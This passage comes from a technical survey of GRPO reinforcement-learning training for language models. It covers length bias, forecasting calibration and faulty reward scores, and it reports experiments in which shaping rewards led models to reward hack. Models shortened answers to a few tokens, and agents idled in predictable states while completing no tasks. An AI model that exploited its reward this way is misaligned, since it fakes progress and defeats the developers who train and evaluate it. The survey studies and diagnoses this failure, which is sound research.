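| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

The rules reach similar peak accuracy but differ more in how well accuracy holds up afterwards. Balanced Aggregation finished first in three of the four settings, although two of those leads were only 0.3 points. Token-level averaging finished last in three, including both settings with the smaller model.

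Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the lengths of their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, which makes GRPO's rule more harmful because the rule discounts long answers. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap in length between wrong and correct answers, which makes token-level averaging more lopsided. The explanation fits the data, but the data cover only two models.

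The training loss also stayed well above zero under token-level averaging and close to zero under the other two rules. This confirms that the long wrong answers carried extra weight. It is weaker evidence that this weight did harm, because an average over tokens moves away from zero whenever the wrong answers contain more tokens than the right ones in a group split evenly between the two.

### Independent tests of the length bias

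*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared GRPO's loss-aggregation rule with token-level averaging. It kept the standard-deviation division in both, so the comparison isolates loss aggregation, unlike the original Dr. GRPO runs. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, GRPO's rule made training unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long answers, training was stable under both rules.

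They attribute the difference to how much responses to the same prompt vary in length. In the first ten steps, the standard deviation of these lengths was 1.10 times the mean for the base model and 0.45 times for the other model. When lengths vary more, so do the weights that GRPO's rule gives to tokens in different responses.

Nohara and colleagues also tried a method meant to shorten answers, which generates 16 responses to each prompt and trains on only the eight shortest. In their runs, it produced longer answers than training with no length control. They suspect that the filter removed the long wrong answers, so training no longer penalized them. This supports the idea that the penalty on long wrong answers is what limits length.

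Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then grew substantially, while correct ones grew only slightly. The same happened with a simpler method that raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. When they trained on correct answers alone, both kinds stayed at a similar length.

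Training on wrong answers thus seems to drive the growth in length, but leaving them out lowered accuracy on Countdown, which was 71.4% with GRPO and 53.6% with correct answers alone. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to the equal split of the advantage across tokens together with the scaling by length. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, because it changes which answers the model learns from and not just the length divisor.

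In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained each of two models separately on only correct answers and on only wrong ones, then tested them with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. On the 2024 AIME, the limit lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 3.9 points after training on wrong answers and by 1.3 points after training on correct ones. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the drops were 5.3 and 3.8 points. This suggests that learning from wrong answers leaves a model more dependent on long outputs than learning from correct ones. Before any of this training, however, the limit lowered the two models' scores by 16.0 and 9.6 points, so even training on wrong answers alone made them less dependent on length. Mu and colleagues also capped answers at 8,192 tokens during training, which favours models that finish within the limit.

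The effect can also be small. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to 100 GSM8K questions had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct answers stayed at 212.

Removing the division by length does not always shorten answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) removed it from GSPO, a variant of GRPO, by multiplying each response's loss by its length. Answers then grew faster during training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was up to 2.9% higher than with GSPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to 6.9% higher for a 30-billion-parameter model.

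Liu, Yin and colleagues trace this result to clipping. GSPO, in the form they used, clips more wrong answers than correct ones, so the correct answers dominate the update and the length divisor mainly favours short correct answers. They consider the length bias minor in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. The training data also affected length. With GSPO, a model that reads both text and images wrote ever shorter answers when trained on one dataset, but its answers grew longer when they added harder mathematics problems.

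Even the number of updates per batch can affect whether answers get longer or shorter during training. Nohara and colleagues found that answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base became shorter and accuracy fell when the team updated the model many times on each large batch of responses. With one update per batch, answers lengthened and accuracy remained stable. A change in length during training is therefore weak evidence for any single cause.

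### Longer answers and useful reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero illustrates how hard it is to separate bias from reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared its answers to 500 MATH questions with those of the base model from which DeepSeek trained it. They measured length in characters and left out answers that ran into the length limit:

| Average length in characters | Before training | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
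|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Correct and wrong answers both became about eight times as long. If the length bias acted on them separately, wrong answers should have grown more, but their length relative to correct ones barely changed. This does not rule out the bias, because the model writes most of an answer before it is clear whether the answer will be correct, so a bias toward longer wrong answers can lengthen correct ones too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also solves harder questions than the base model, and Liu and colleagues suggest that harder questions need longer answers.

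They also examined self-reflection, such as a model's remark that it should check a step again. The base model already made such remarks before reinforcement learning, though less often. They took questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had made at least one such remark, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate. Frequent self-checking therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the extra length helps, although self-checking might still help the model explore during training.

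Nohara and colleagues measured the value of length more directly by training several versions of each model with different length penalties and comparing accuracy across the resulting answer lengths. In many cases accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% when it was trained without a length penalty and its answers exceeded 12,000 tokens. On the harder 2025 AIME, the same model's accuracy kept rising with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

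For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the peak remained when all versions had the same training time and when the maximum answer length was doubled to 64,000 tokens, so neither unequal computation nor cut-off answers caused it.

Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and checked whether the most frequent final answer was correct. This measure generally kept improving as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. Longer reasoning made the correct answer the most frequent one on more questions, but it also spread more of the individual attempts across other answers. A developer who takes a majority vote over many answers can therefore benefit from lengths that make a single answer less reliable.

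## Training experiments on reward hacking through shaping terms

Developers often add a shaping term to the reward, such as a small penalty for long answers. When every response in a group fails, all the differences between their rewards come from the shaping term, and dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences into full-size advantages. In controlled experiments from 2026, models trained this way learned to maximize the shaping term and almost stopped solving the task. Leaving out the division from the start of training prevented this in every setting where the experimenters tried it, but it cannot fix a shaping term that rewards the wrong behaviour.

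### Why a smaller coefficient does not help

Suppose four responses all fail, and the shaping term gives them rewards of λ, 2λ, 3λ and 4λ. Their mean is 2.5λ and their standard deviation is 1.12λ. Both are proportional to λ, so it cancels, and for every λ above zero the advantages are

−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34

If a developer cut λ from 0.1 to 0.001 to weaken the term, these advantages would stay the same. With mean subtraction alone, they would shrink a hundredfold. λ stops canceling only when the spread of the rewards is about as small as the constant that trainers add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 10⁻⁶, the advantages fall to about half their size when λ is also 10⁻⁶.

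In a mixed group, the coefficient λ still matters. If the first of the four responses had succeeded and earned an extra reward of 1, most of the spread in rewards would come from the gap between success and failure. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation would be 0.42, and the advantages of the three failures would differ in steps of 0.024, compared with 0.89 in the all-fail group.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same contrast for a method that treats the majority answer in a group as correct. The coefficient approximately cancels when all responses agree with the majority, but generally does not when some disagree. The same algebra applies to groups whose responses are all correct, where a brevity term can become the only signal.

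All-fail groups are most common on hard tasks, where developers are also most tempted to add shaping terms. With five responses per group, a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 produces an all-fail group 59% of the time, compared with 3% at a success rate of 0.5.

### A brevity penalty on mathematics problems

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, tested a penalty of this kind on mathematics problems. The reward was

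r = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − λ · min(length/512, 1)

with length in characters and λ = 0.3 in the main experiment. Among wrong answers, the shortest gets the highest reward. Yu based the penalty on an earlier incident in which a search agent's answers shrank from about 24 to about 7 characters under a hand-tuned reward.

The experiment concerned the filter in dynamic sampling, which is meant to discard groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. In verl, an open-source training library, users choose which number the filter compares within a group, such as correctness or total reward. The choice makes no difference when the reward depends only on correctness, because the two numbers are the same. Adding a brevity penalty usually gives the responses in an all-wrong group different total rewards, so a filter that compares total reward keeps the group.

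Yu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for 40 steps, with 32 prompts per step and five responses to each. The three variants differed only in which groups' advantages the trainer set to zero. Accuracy on the test problems started at about 71.5%, and each variant ran four times:

| Filter | Groups removed per step, out of 32 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0% ± 11.2 |
| Total reward | about 2 early in training | 4.0% ± 0.8 |
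| Correctness | 16 to 24 | 75.4% ± 0.5 |

Without a filter, one run ended at 24.7% and the other three below 5%. In both failing variants, final answers were about 3 to 18 tokens long. The filter on total reward removed whole batches only after the model had collapsed and its answers within each group had become identical.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of all-fail groups, because the correctness filter also removes all-correct groups, where the division amplifies the brevity penalty in the same way. The model started with an accuracy above 70%, so many of the groups removed early in training were probably all correct.

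Yu repeated the comparison in verl's own DAPO trainer, which replaces filtered groups instead of setting their advantages to zero. The two runs differed only in whether the filter compared total reward or correctness. With total reward, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0% and mean length from 266 to 14 tokens. With correctness, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.3% and mean length from 271 to 310 tokens. The trainer had to generate extra responses in 29 of 40 steps when filtering on correctness but in none when filtering on total reward, so the harmful setting took less computation. It also produced no error or warning. DAPO's published recipe avoids this problem because it filters on correctness.

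Yu's other tests had one run per combination of setting and filter. The table gives final accuracy in percent, with λ = 0.3 unless stated:

| Setting | No filter | Filter on total reward | Filter on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, λ = 0.1 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K, λ = 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 73.6 |
| GSM8K, longest wrong answer scores best | 73.6 | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| GSM8K, format term | 74.5 | 73.6 | 76.9 |
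| GSM8K, GSPO in place of GRPO | 3.0 | 0.0 | 73.4 |
| GSM8K, no division | 71.8 | 74.7 | 73.8 |
| MATH | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.4 |
| MATH, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.7 |
| MATH, 7-billion-parameter model, no division | 67.5 | 63.9 | 66.5 |

The 7-billion-parameter model also fell to zero on MATH within 30 steps, so the collapse does not require a weak model. On GSM8K, the same model started at 91.3% and had at most one all-fail group in a batch of 32. Yu therefore expected little pressure toward collapse there and did not run the comparison.

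Larger values of λ made the model collapse sooner. This wouldn't be expected from unanimous groups alone, where normalization cancels λ, but in mixed groups a larger λ still puts more pressure on length.

Two shaping terms did not cause a collapse. One gave the highest reward to the longest wrong answer, and the other penalized wrong answers that lacked the expected answer marker. Yu suggests that shaping is most dangerous when the easiest way to earn the reward destroys the answer, as cutting a solution short does. Padding a solution or adding a marker leaves the answer intact. Another possible explanation is that the format term stops varying once all answers in a group carry the marker, so the division has nothing to amplify. The length term may also have had little left to reward if it kept the cap of 512 characters, because answers averaged about 270 tokens at the start and many would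 already have reached the cap.

Removing the standard-deviation division avoided the collapse with every filter setting. Yu labels these runs Dr. GRPO, but they left the treatment of length unchanged, so they isolate the effect of the division. In a typical all-fail group with rewards between −0.30 and −0.05, the advantages reach about ±1.4 with the division and ±0.12 without it. In a mixed group, they still reach about ±0.7 without it. The brevity penalty still shortened answers on GSM8K, which ended at 151 to 202 tokens, without a loss of accuracy.

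The correctness filter still worked when the checker made some mistakes. When Yu randomly reversed 5% or 15% of the checker's verdicts, final accuracy after correcting for this noise was 74.5% and 75.6%, respectively. These tests, like most of the others, were single runs of 40 steps. Yu also used only one model family and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

### Agents rewarded for predicting their next observation

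Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a similar collapse in agents that act over many steps. The main test environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent had up to 50 steps to complete a task and earned 10 for success and nothing for failure, with a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action. To give the agent more frequent feedback, Wang also asked it to predict features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared each prediction with the actual observation and assigned the prediction a score Φₜ between 0 and 1.

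The shaping reward at each step was λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1. Over a whole episode, all the scores except the first and last cancel, so the shaping rewards total at most 0.1, or one hundredth of the reward for success. The shaping reward resembles classical potential-based shaping, but the proof that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not apply here, because Φₜ measures the agent's own predictions and therefore depends on its policy.

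With this reward and GRPO's division, Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all collapsed. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate peaked at 34.4% at training step 25 and reached zero by training step 85. The collapsed models predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks.

In Wang's replays of episodes from the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model, the agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3%, so some routine measures of behaviour improved as the agent stopped solving tasks. The paper's title refers to the puzzle of why a creature whose brain minimizes surprise, as some theories propose, would not stay in a dark room where nothing unexpected happens.

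Wang explains the collapse as a feedback loop. Success is rare at first, so many groups are all-fail. In those groups, the division amplifies differences in prediction reward, which pushes the agent toward predictable situations. The agent then completes fewer tasks, so even more groups are all-fail. In the two runs that logged the share of all-fail groups throughout, that share reached 100% as the success rate fell to zero.

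Wang tested the cancellation by setting λ to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and the final success rates were 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%, so a tenfold change in λ made no visible difference. The invalid-action penalty could also explain this result, because it too varies within all-fail groups, and λ would matter little if the penalty supplied most of the spread. Wang points out that baseline runs had the same penalty and did not collapse, so the penalty alone cannot explain the collapse.

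Wang then changed one setting at a time. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model in late training, averaged over six checks of 32 episodes each, and in a final test of 140 games:

| Training method | Late training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
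| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward with division, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |

Removing the division restored baseline performance, but the prediction reward then brought no benefit. Dropping all-fail groups also prevented the collapse. Wang calls this a partial rescue because the success rate was about 10 points below the baseline late in training. In the larger final test, the gap was 2 points. Each row is one run, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence.

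### Why pooling steps permits larger advantages

Advantages of 7 or more are possible because Wang's training software treats every step as a separate sample and computes the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. Four episodes of up to 50 steps each give as many as 200 values. If the software compared only the four episodes, advantages that large would be impossible.

A value gets the largest possible advantage when it stands alone and all the others are equal. For n values, this maximum is

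(n − 1)/√n

which is 1.5 for n = 4 and about 14 for n = 200. The formula uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1 instead of n. With the version used for GRPO above, the limits are similar, at 1.7 and 14. A rare step on which the prediction score rises can therefore receive a much larger push than any whole episode could in a group of four.

Pooling also explains why the limit on the total shaping reward does not prevent reward hacking. Gains and losses in prediction score nearly cancel over an episode, but the trainer divides by the spread across individual steps, which remains as long as the score keeps moving up and down.

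### Conditions for collapse

Wang removed one ingredient at a time from the 4-billion-parameter model's training in ALFWorld. The collapse occurred only when the prediction reward, all-fail groups and division by the group's standard deviation were all present. Larger groups did not prevent it. With the number of episodes per step held constant, success fell to zero at step 85 with groups of four, step 135 with groups of eight and step 80 with groups of 16.

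Whether training collapsed also depended on the type of division. GiGPO, which adds finer groups of comparable steps but keeps the within-group division, also collapsed. RLOO, PPO and REINFORCE++ did not collapse with the same prediction reward. REINFORCE++ also divides by a standard deviation, but computes it across the whole batch, so a few all-fail groups cannot determine the divisor. Its success rate was 48.4% with the prediction reward and 55.2% without it. These comparisons used single runs and small evaluations, so they are evidence about whether a method collapses but not about which method performs best.

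Reward hacking through a shaping term does not always require groups in which every response fails. In WebShop, an online shopping simulation with graded task scores, training with the prediction reward ended with success rates of 1.0% in the easier version and 0.5% in the harder one, compared with 60.4% and 29.2% without it. Wang attributes the low rates to task scores that varied too little within groups to outweigh the prediction reward. Removing the division from the group normalization while keeping the prediction reward raised the success rate in the easier version to 59.4%.

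From these results, Wang proposes a criterion based on variance. A shaping reward is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while that variation dominates the advantages. Its size and how often the agent receives it matter less. Wang tested the criterion on other extra rewards in ALFWorld, all with the division in place:

| Extra reward | Kept varying within groups | Agent could influence it | Success rate late in training |
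|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own stated confidence | No | Yes | 49.5% |
| Accuracy on recall questions | Yes | Yes | 44.3% |
| Increases in prediction score only | Yes | Yes | 28.1% |
| Random noise of matched variance | Yes | No | 23.4% |
| Change in prediction score | Yes | Yes | 1.0% |

The agent soon reported high confidence every time, so the confidence reward became constant and training continued normally, although success in the 140-game test was only 38.6%. The noise reward did serious damage but did not reduce success to zero, which suggests that total collapse also requires a reward the agent can learn to raise.

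The criterion cannot reliably predict a collapse. The recall reward varied throughout training and the agent could influence it, yet final test success was 44.3%, level with the 44.1% average of three baseline runs. The reward for increases in prediction score met the same conditions and slowed learning without causing a collapse. Wang suggests that the missing condition may be a degenerate behaviour that earns the maximum reward with no downside for the agent, such as repeating one action in a fully predictable place. This fits Yu's suggestion that shortcuts are most harmful when they destroy the answer.

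Models can also reach a similar state without a prediction reward. Wang replaced that reward with a separate loss that trained the model to imitate correct predictions, and the group's standard deviation does not rescale this loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did not collapse, but the 8-billion-parameter model fell to zero success in two of three runs. A collapse alone is therefore not evidence that dividing by the standard deviation caused it.

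### Length penalties on wrong answers

Correct-only shaping, which applies the shaping term only to correct answers, avoids amplification in all-fail groups. All wrong answers get the same reward, so an all-fail group provides no learning signal. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), applying a length reward only to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than applying it to all answers. The paper attributes the difference to conflicting signals when all answers get the length reward, since a short wrong answer can then earn about as much as a long correct one.

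Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested how much a length term on wrong answers matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps in groups of 16. Correct answers earned a brevity bonus with weight 0.3, and wrong answers had a separate length term with weight w. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on 500 MATH problems with answers of 5,553 tokens on average:

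| Weight w on wrong answers | Final accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even when the term's weight was 30 times smaller than the bonus's. Lee and colleagues conclude that length terms on wrong answers are the main cause of collapse. However, one of the two runs that applied the length term only to correct answers also collapsed.

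Other details of the study also weaken its conclusion. Lee and colleagues explain the collapse by a penalty on long wrong answers, but the formula they print penalizes short wrong answers more. They also argue that the advantages in an all-wrong group grow without limit as the answers become similar in length. Dividing by the group's standard deviation prevents this growth. The problem is that the advantages do not shrink as the lengths converge, and in a group of two they stay at 1 and −1 however small the difference.

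All-wrong groups were probably too rare to be the whole explanation. At a success rate of 0.2, only 2.8% of groups of 16 are all wrong. All-correct groups are much more common on easier problems, making up 19% of groups at a success rate of 0.9. In those groups, rewards differ only in the brevity bonus, and dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies those differences whatever the bonus's weight. This could explain why a correct-only run collapsed. It could also explain the collapse of GRPO-LEAD, an existing method. Lee and colleagues count it among the methods with a length term on wrong answers, but the formula they print gives every wrong answer a reward of −1.

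The paper's own method, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), adjusts the bonus as training proceeds. It compares the length of each correct answer with a recent average and reduces the bonus's weight when accuracy falls. It reached 88.4% accuracy with answers averaging 2,134 tokens, though accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The paper reports only one run, so the result doesn't show how reliably the method prevents collapse.

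Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a length factor instead of adding a penalty. Their method, GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), uses

reward = R / (1 + α · length / mean length in the group)

where R is the task reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, a wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so this is a form of correct-only shaping. When they added a length penalty to the reward instead, performance fell at every penalty strength they tried. The length reward from *Kimi k1.5* also led to collapse in their test. It penalizes long wrong answers, so it creates differences within all-fail groups.

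GR³ shortened answers without this loss. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on the 2024 AIME with 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for GRPO.

Li, Lou and colleagues argue that with graded rewards, multiplication limits the effect of length on poor answers because a low R shrinks the length differences. This fails when all answers in a group have the same low score above zero. If every R is 0.05, the factor 0.05 cancels in the division just as λ does, and length determines the advantages. In groups with varied scores, differences in R affect the advantages more than length does, and multiplication works as intended.

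When every response in a group is correct, some of the longer ones must get negative advantages, however small the penalty strength α is, because advantages in a group sum to zero. Li, Lou and colleagues therefore discard groups in which every response earns the maximum reward. In other groups, they choose α so that a top-scoring answer of average length almost always keeps an advantage of at least zero.

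Restricting the length penalty to correct answers also fails to help if the penalty divides by the spread of lengths in the group. Arora and Zanette (2025) penalize correct answers according to how many standard deviations their length lies above the group's mean. On easy questions, where answers have similar lengths, a difference of a few tokens can then change the reward a lot. In Li, Lou and colleagues' comparison, this method matched GRPO on the 2024 AIME but scored only 60.5% or 76.0% on MATH problems, depending on the penalty's strength, compared with 87.2% for GRPO.

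Speed rewards can cause similar problems. *LightningRL* (2026) trains models that generate several tokens at once and rewards both accuracy and speed. It reports that when every answer in a group is wrong, speed dominates the reward, which often leads to reward hacking. Training collapsed unless the trainer discarded groups with nearly equal speeds. But that filter can keep all-wrong groups whose speeds differ, so its success does not show that all-wrong groups caused the collapse.

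### What removing the division leaves unsolved

Without the division, λ again determines how much the shaping term counts, but giving up can still earn a higher combined reward than trying. Under Yu's reward with λ = 0.3, an attempt of 512 characters or more earns p − 0.3 on average, where p is its chance of being correct, while a wrong answer of a few characters earns almost 0. On any problem with p below 0.3, the model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving up at once. Yu's runs without the division did not show this behaviour, but 40 steps may be too few for it to develop. Correct-only shaping removes the incentive, because a long attempt then earns 0.7p on average and a wrong answer earns 0.

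Leaving out the division may also protect less when nearly all groups in a batch fail. The shaping term then supplies most of the update, and optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel a reduction in the scale of the whole update. Neither Yu nor Wang tested this case from the start of training.

Switching off the division did not rescue a model that had already collapsed. Wang resumed training without it from a checkpoint that had spent 70 steps at zero success. The advantages shrank to about 0.1, but success stayed at zero in all 11 checks over the next 50 steps because there were no successful episodes to reinforce. Slowly reducing λ to zero also failed, whereas a faster schedule that finished before performance began to fall ended at 40.1% success. Yu recommends monitoring the share of all-fail groups and the average response length, because length fell before accuracy did in the runs that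 collapsed.

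## Experiments with noisy outcomes and faulty scores

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can distort training even when every score is correct. It makes a model trained to forecast chance events overconfident, and larger groups do not help. When some scores are wrong, the division limits how much one extreme score can change the model, but it also erases the differences among the correctly scored responses and enlarges small errors. Removing the division fixes the forecasting problem, but a model can still learn to exploit a faulty reward model.

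### Forecasts of chance outcomes

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability q that a yes-or-no event happens. Each training example contains only the outcome, because the true probability can't be observed. The reward is log q if the event happened and log(1 − q) if it did not. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster earns the highest expected reward by stating the true probability. Training that raises the average reward should therefore produce calibrated forecasts, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

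The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers. Instead of a language model, it used a small table of adjustable probabilities to select one of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each question. With RLOO, PPO or mean subtraction alone, the forecasts settled close to the true rates. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, they went to 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and to 0.01 for every category with a rate below it.

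In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a given gene would strongly change a pattern of gene activity in cells. The outcomes came from a laboratory screen that used CRISPR, a technique for targeting individual genes. The model was tested on genes whose suppression it had not seen in training. Each group had four responses.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial questions | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
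|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, after sorting the forecasts into ten bins. Accuracy depends only on whether a forecast falls on the correct side of 0.5, so it hardly changes when forecasts become too extreme, and a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem.

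The size of the CRISPR gap depends partly on when training stopped. Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO at step 180, where the other three methods did best, although GRPO's reward on validation data had begun to fall earlier. They chose the later checkpoint to see where GRPO's forecasts ended up, but an earlier one might have been less overconfident. Clipping does not explain the result, since changing the clipping threshold and the number of updates per batch made almost no difference on the artificial questions.

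### Why the division shrinks the penalty for confident mistakes

All forecasts in a group face the same outcome. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half the group says 0.7 while the other half says 0.9:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the 0.7 forecast | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Score of the 0.9 forecast | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
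| Advantage of the 0.9 forecast, mean subtraction | 0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Advantage of the 0.9 forecast, with division | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The bolder forecast of 0.9 scores 0.25 more than the honest one if the event happens and 1.10 less if it does not. The log score discourages exaggeration because the loss from a confident mistake is over four times the gain from a confident success. Mean subtraction preserves that ratio, and training makes the 0.9 forecast less likely.

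The standard deviation is 0.13 when the event happens and 0.55 when it does not. Dividing by it turns both the small gain and the large loss into advantages of size 1. The gain comes more often, so training now makes the 0.9 forecast more likely. In any group with two distinct forecasts, the higher forecast has a positive average advantage whenever the event is more likely than not, however exaggerated that forecast is.

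For groups with many different forecasts, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximation. The expected advantage of a forecast q is about

p · (r(q, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r(q, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀

Here p is the true probability, and r(q, 1) and r(q, 0) are the scores of a forecast q if the event happens and if it does not. The group's scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ if it does not. Once the forecasts cluster above one half, σ₀ exceeds σ₁, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty for being wrong more than the reward for being right.

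A short calculation shows that this effect compounds. If the forecasts cluster tightly around a value m, σ₁/σ₀ is about (1 − m)/m. Training then acts as if the odds of the event were the true odds multiplied by m/(1 − m). With p = 0.7 and forecasts around 0.7, the apparent probability is 0.84. When the forecasts reach 0.84, the apparent probability rises to 0.93, and when they reach 0.93, it rises to 0.97. This drift is absent only when the event's probability is exactly one half. The ratio (1 − m)/m is the same for every smooth proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of the forecast. This supports Bereket and Leskovec's conjecture that the overconfidence is not specific to the log score.

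Larger groups do not solve the problem. In the earlier example of a cautious and a risky answer, chance affected each response separately, and in a very large group the division changed only how much the prompt counted. Here, the whole group shares the same chance outcome. The question therefore behaves like two prompts with the same wording, one for each outcome, and the division gives them different weights because their spreads differ. A larger group estimates each spread more precisely but does not make them equal.

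### Later work on event forecasters

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In large groups, training acts as if each outcome's probability were proportional to its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome. This can cause errors other than overconfidence. For example, suppose the true probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, and the forecasts cluster around these values and differ only in the probability they give the leading outcome. Under the log score, the apparent probabilities become about 31%, 35% and 35%, so training pushes the leading outcome below the other two.

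Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched a dated news archive before each forecast. They trained it on 1,028 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket. One pair of runs used the Brier score as the reward and another used the log score, and the two runs in each pair differed only in whether they used this division. The researchers evaluated every saved checkpoint on later events.

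In both pairs, the division made the forecasts progressively worse on both scores, including the one not used as the run's reward. The accuracy of the top-ranked outcome did not differ significantly. Most of the damage was to reliability, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the forecasts were too extreme. Each comparison used only questions that both models answered with a valid forecast, so malformed answers cannot explain the difference.

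Other developers have left out the division for similar reasons. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) omits it when training GPT-OSS-120B, to keep the scoring rule on its original scale. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also omits it when training models to state their confidence in an answer, and cites Bereket and Leskovec.

### One extreme score in a group of eight

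A chance outcome misleads in any single case but is right on average. A faulty scorer, such as a reward model that badly overrates one response, has no such guarantee. Suppose seven responses have honest scores of 1 to 7, and the eighth deserves a 4 but can receive a much higher score by mistake. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Score of the eighth response | Its advantage | Advantage of the honest 7 | Advantage of the honest 1 | Gap between the 7 and the 1 |
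|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.60 | −1.60 | 3.21 |
| 20 | 2.49 | 0.18 | −0.89 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 2.64 | −0.28 | −0.47 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0.02 |

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that as one score in a group of G responses grows without limit, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) and all the others approach −1/√(G − 1). In a group of eight, these limits are 2.65 and −0.38, the same advantages that GRPO gives to one correct answer and seven wrong ones. An extreme scoring error therefore makes GRPO treat graded rewards as if they were right-or-wrong, with the overrated response as the only correct answer.

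Omitting the division avoids this loss of contrast, because the honest responses keep their one-point differences, but it lets the faulty response dominate the update. With a faulty score of 100, mean subtraction gives the eighth response an advantage of 84, while the honest responses get between −15 and −9.

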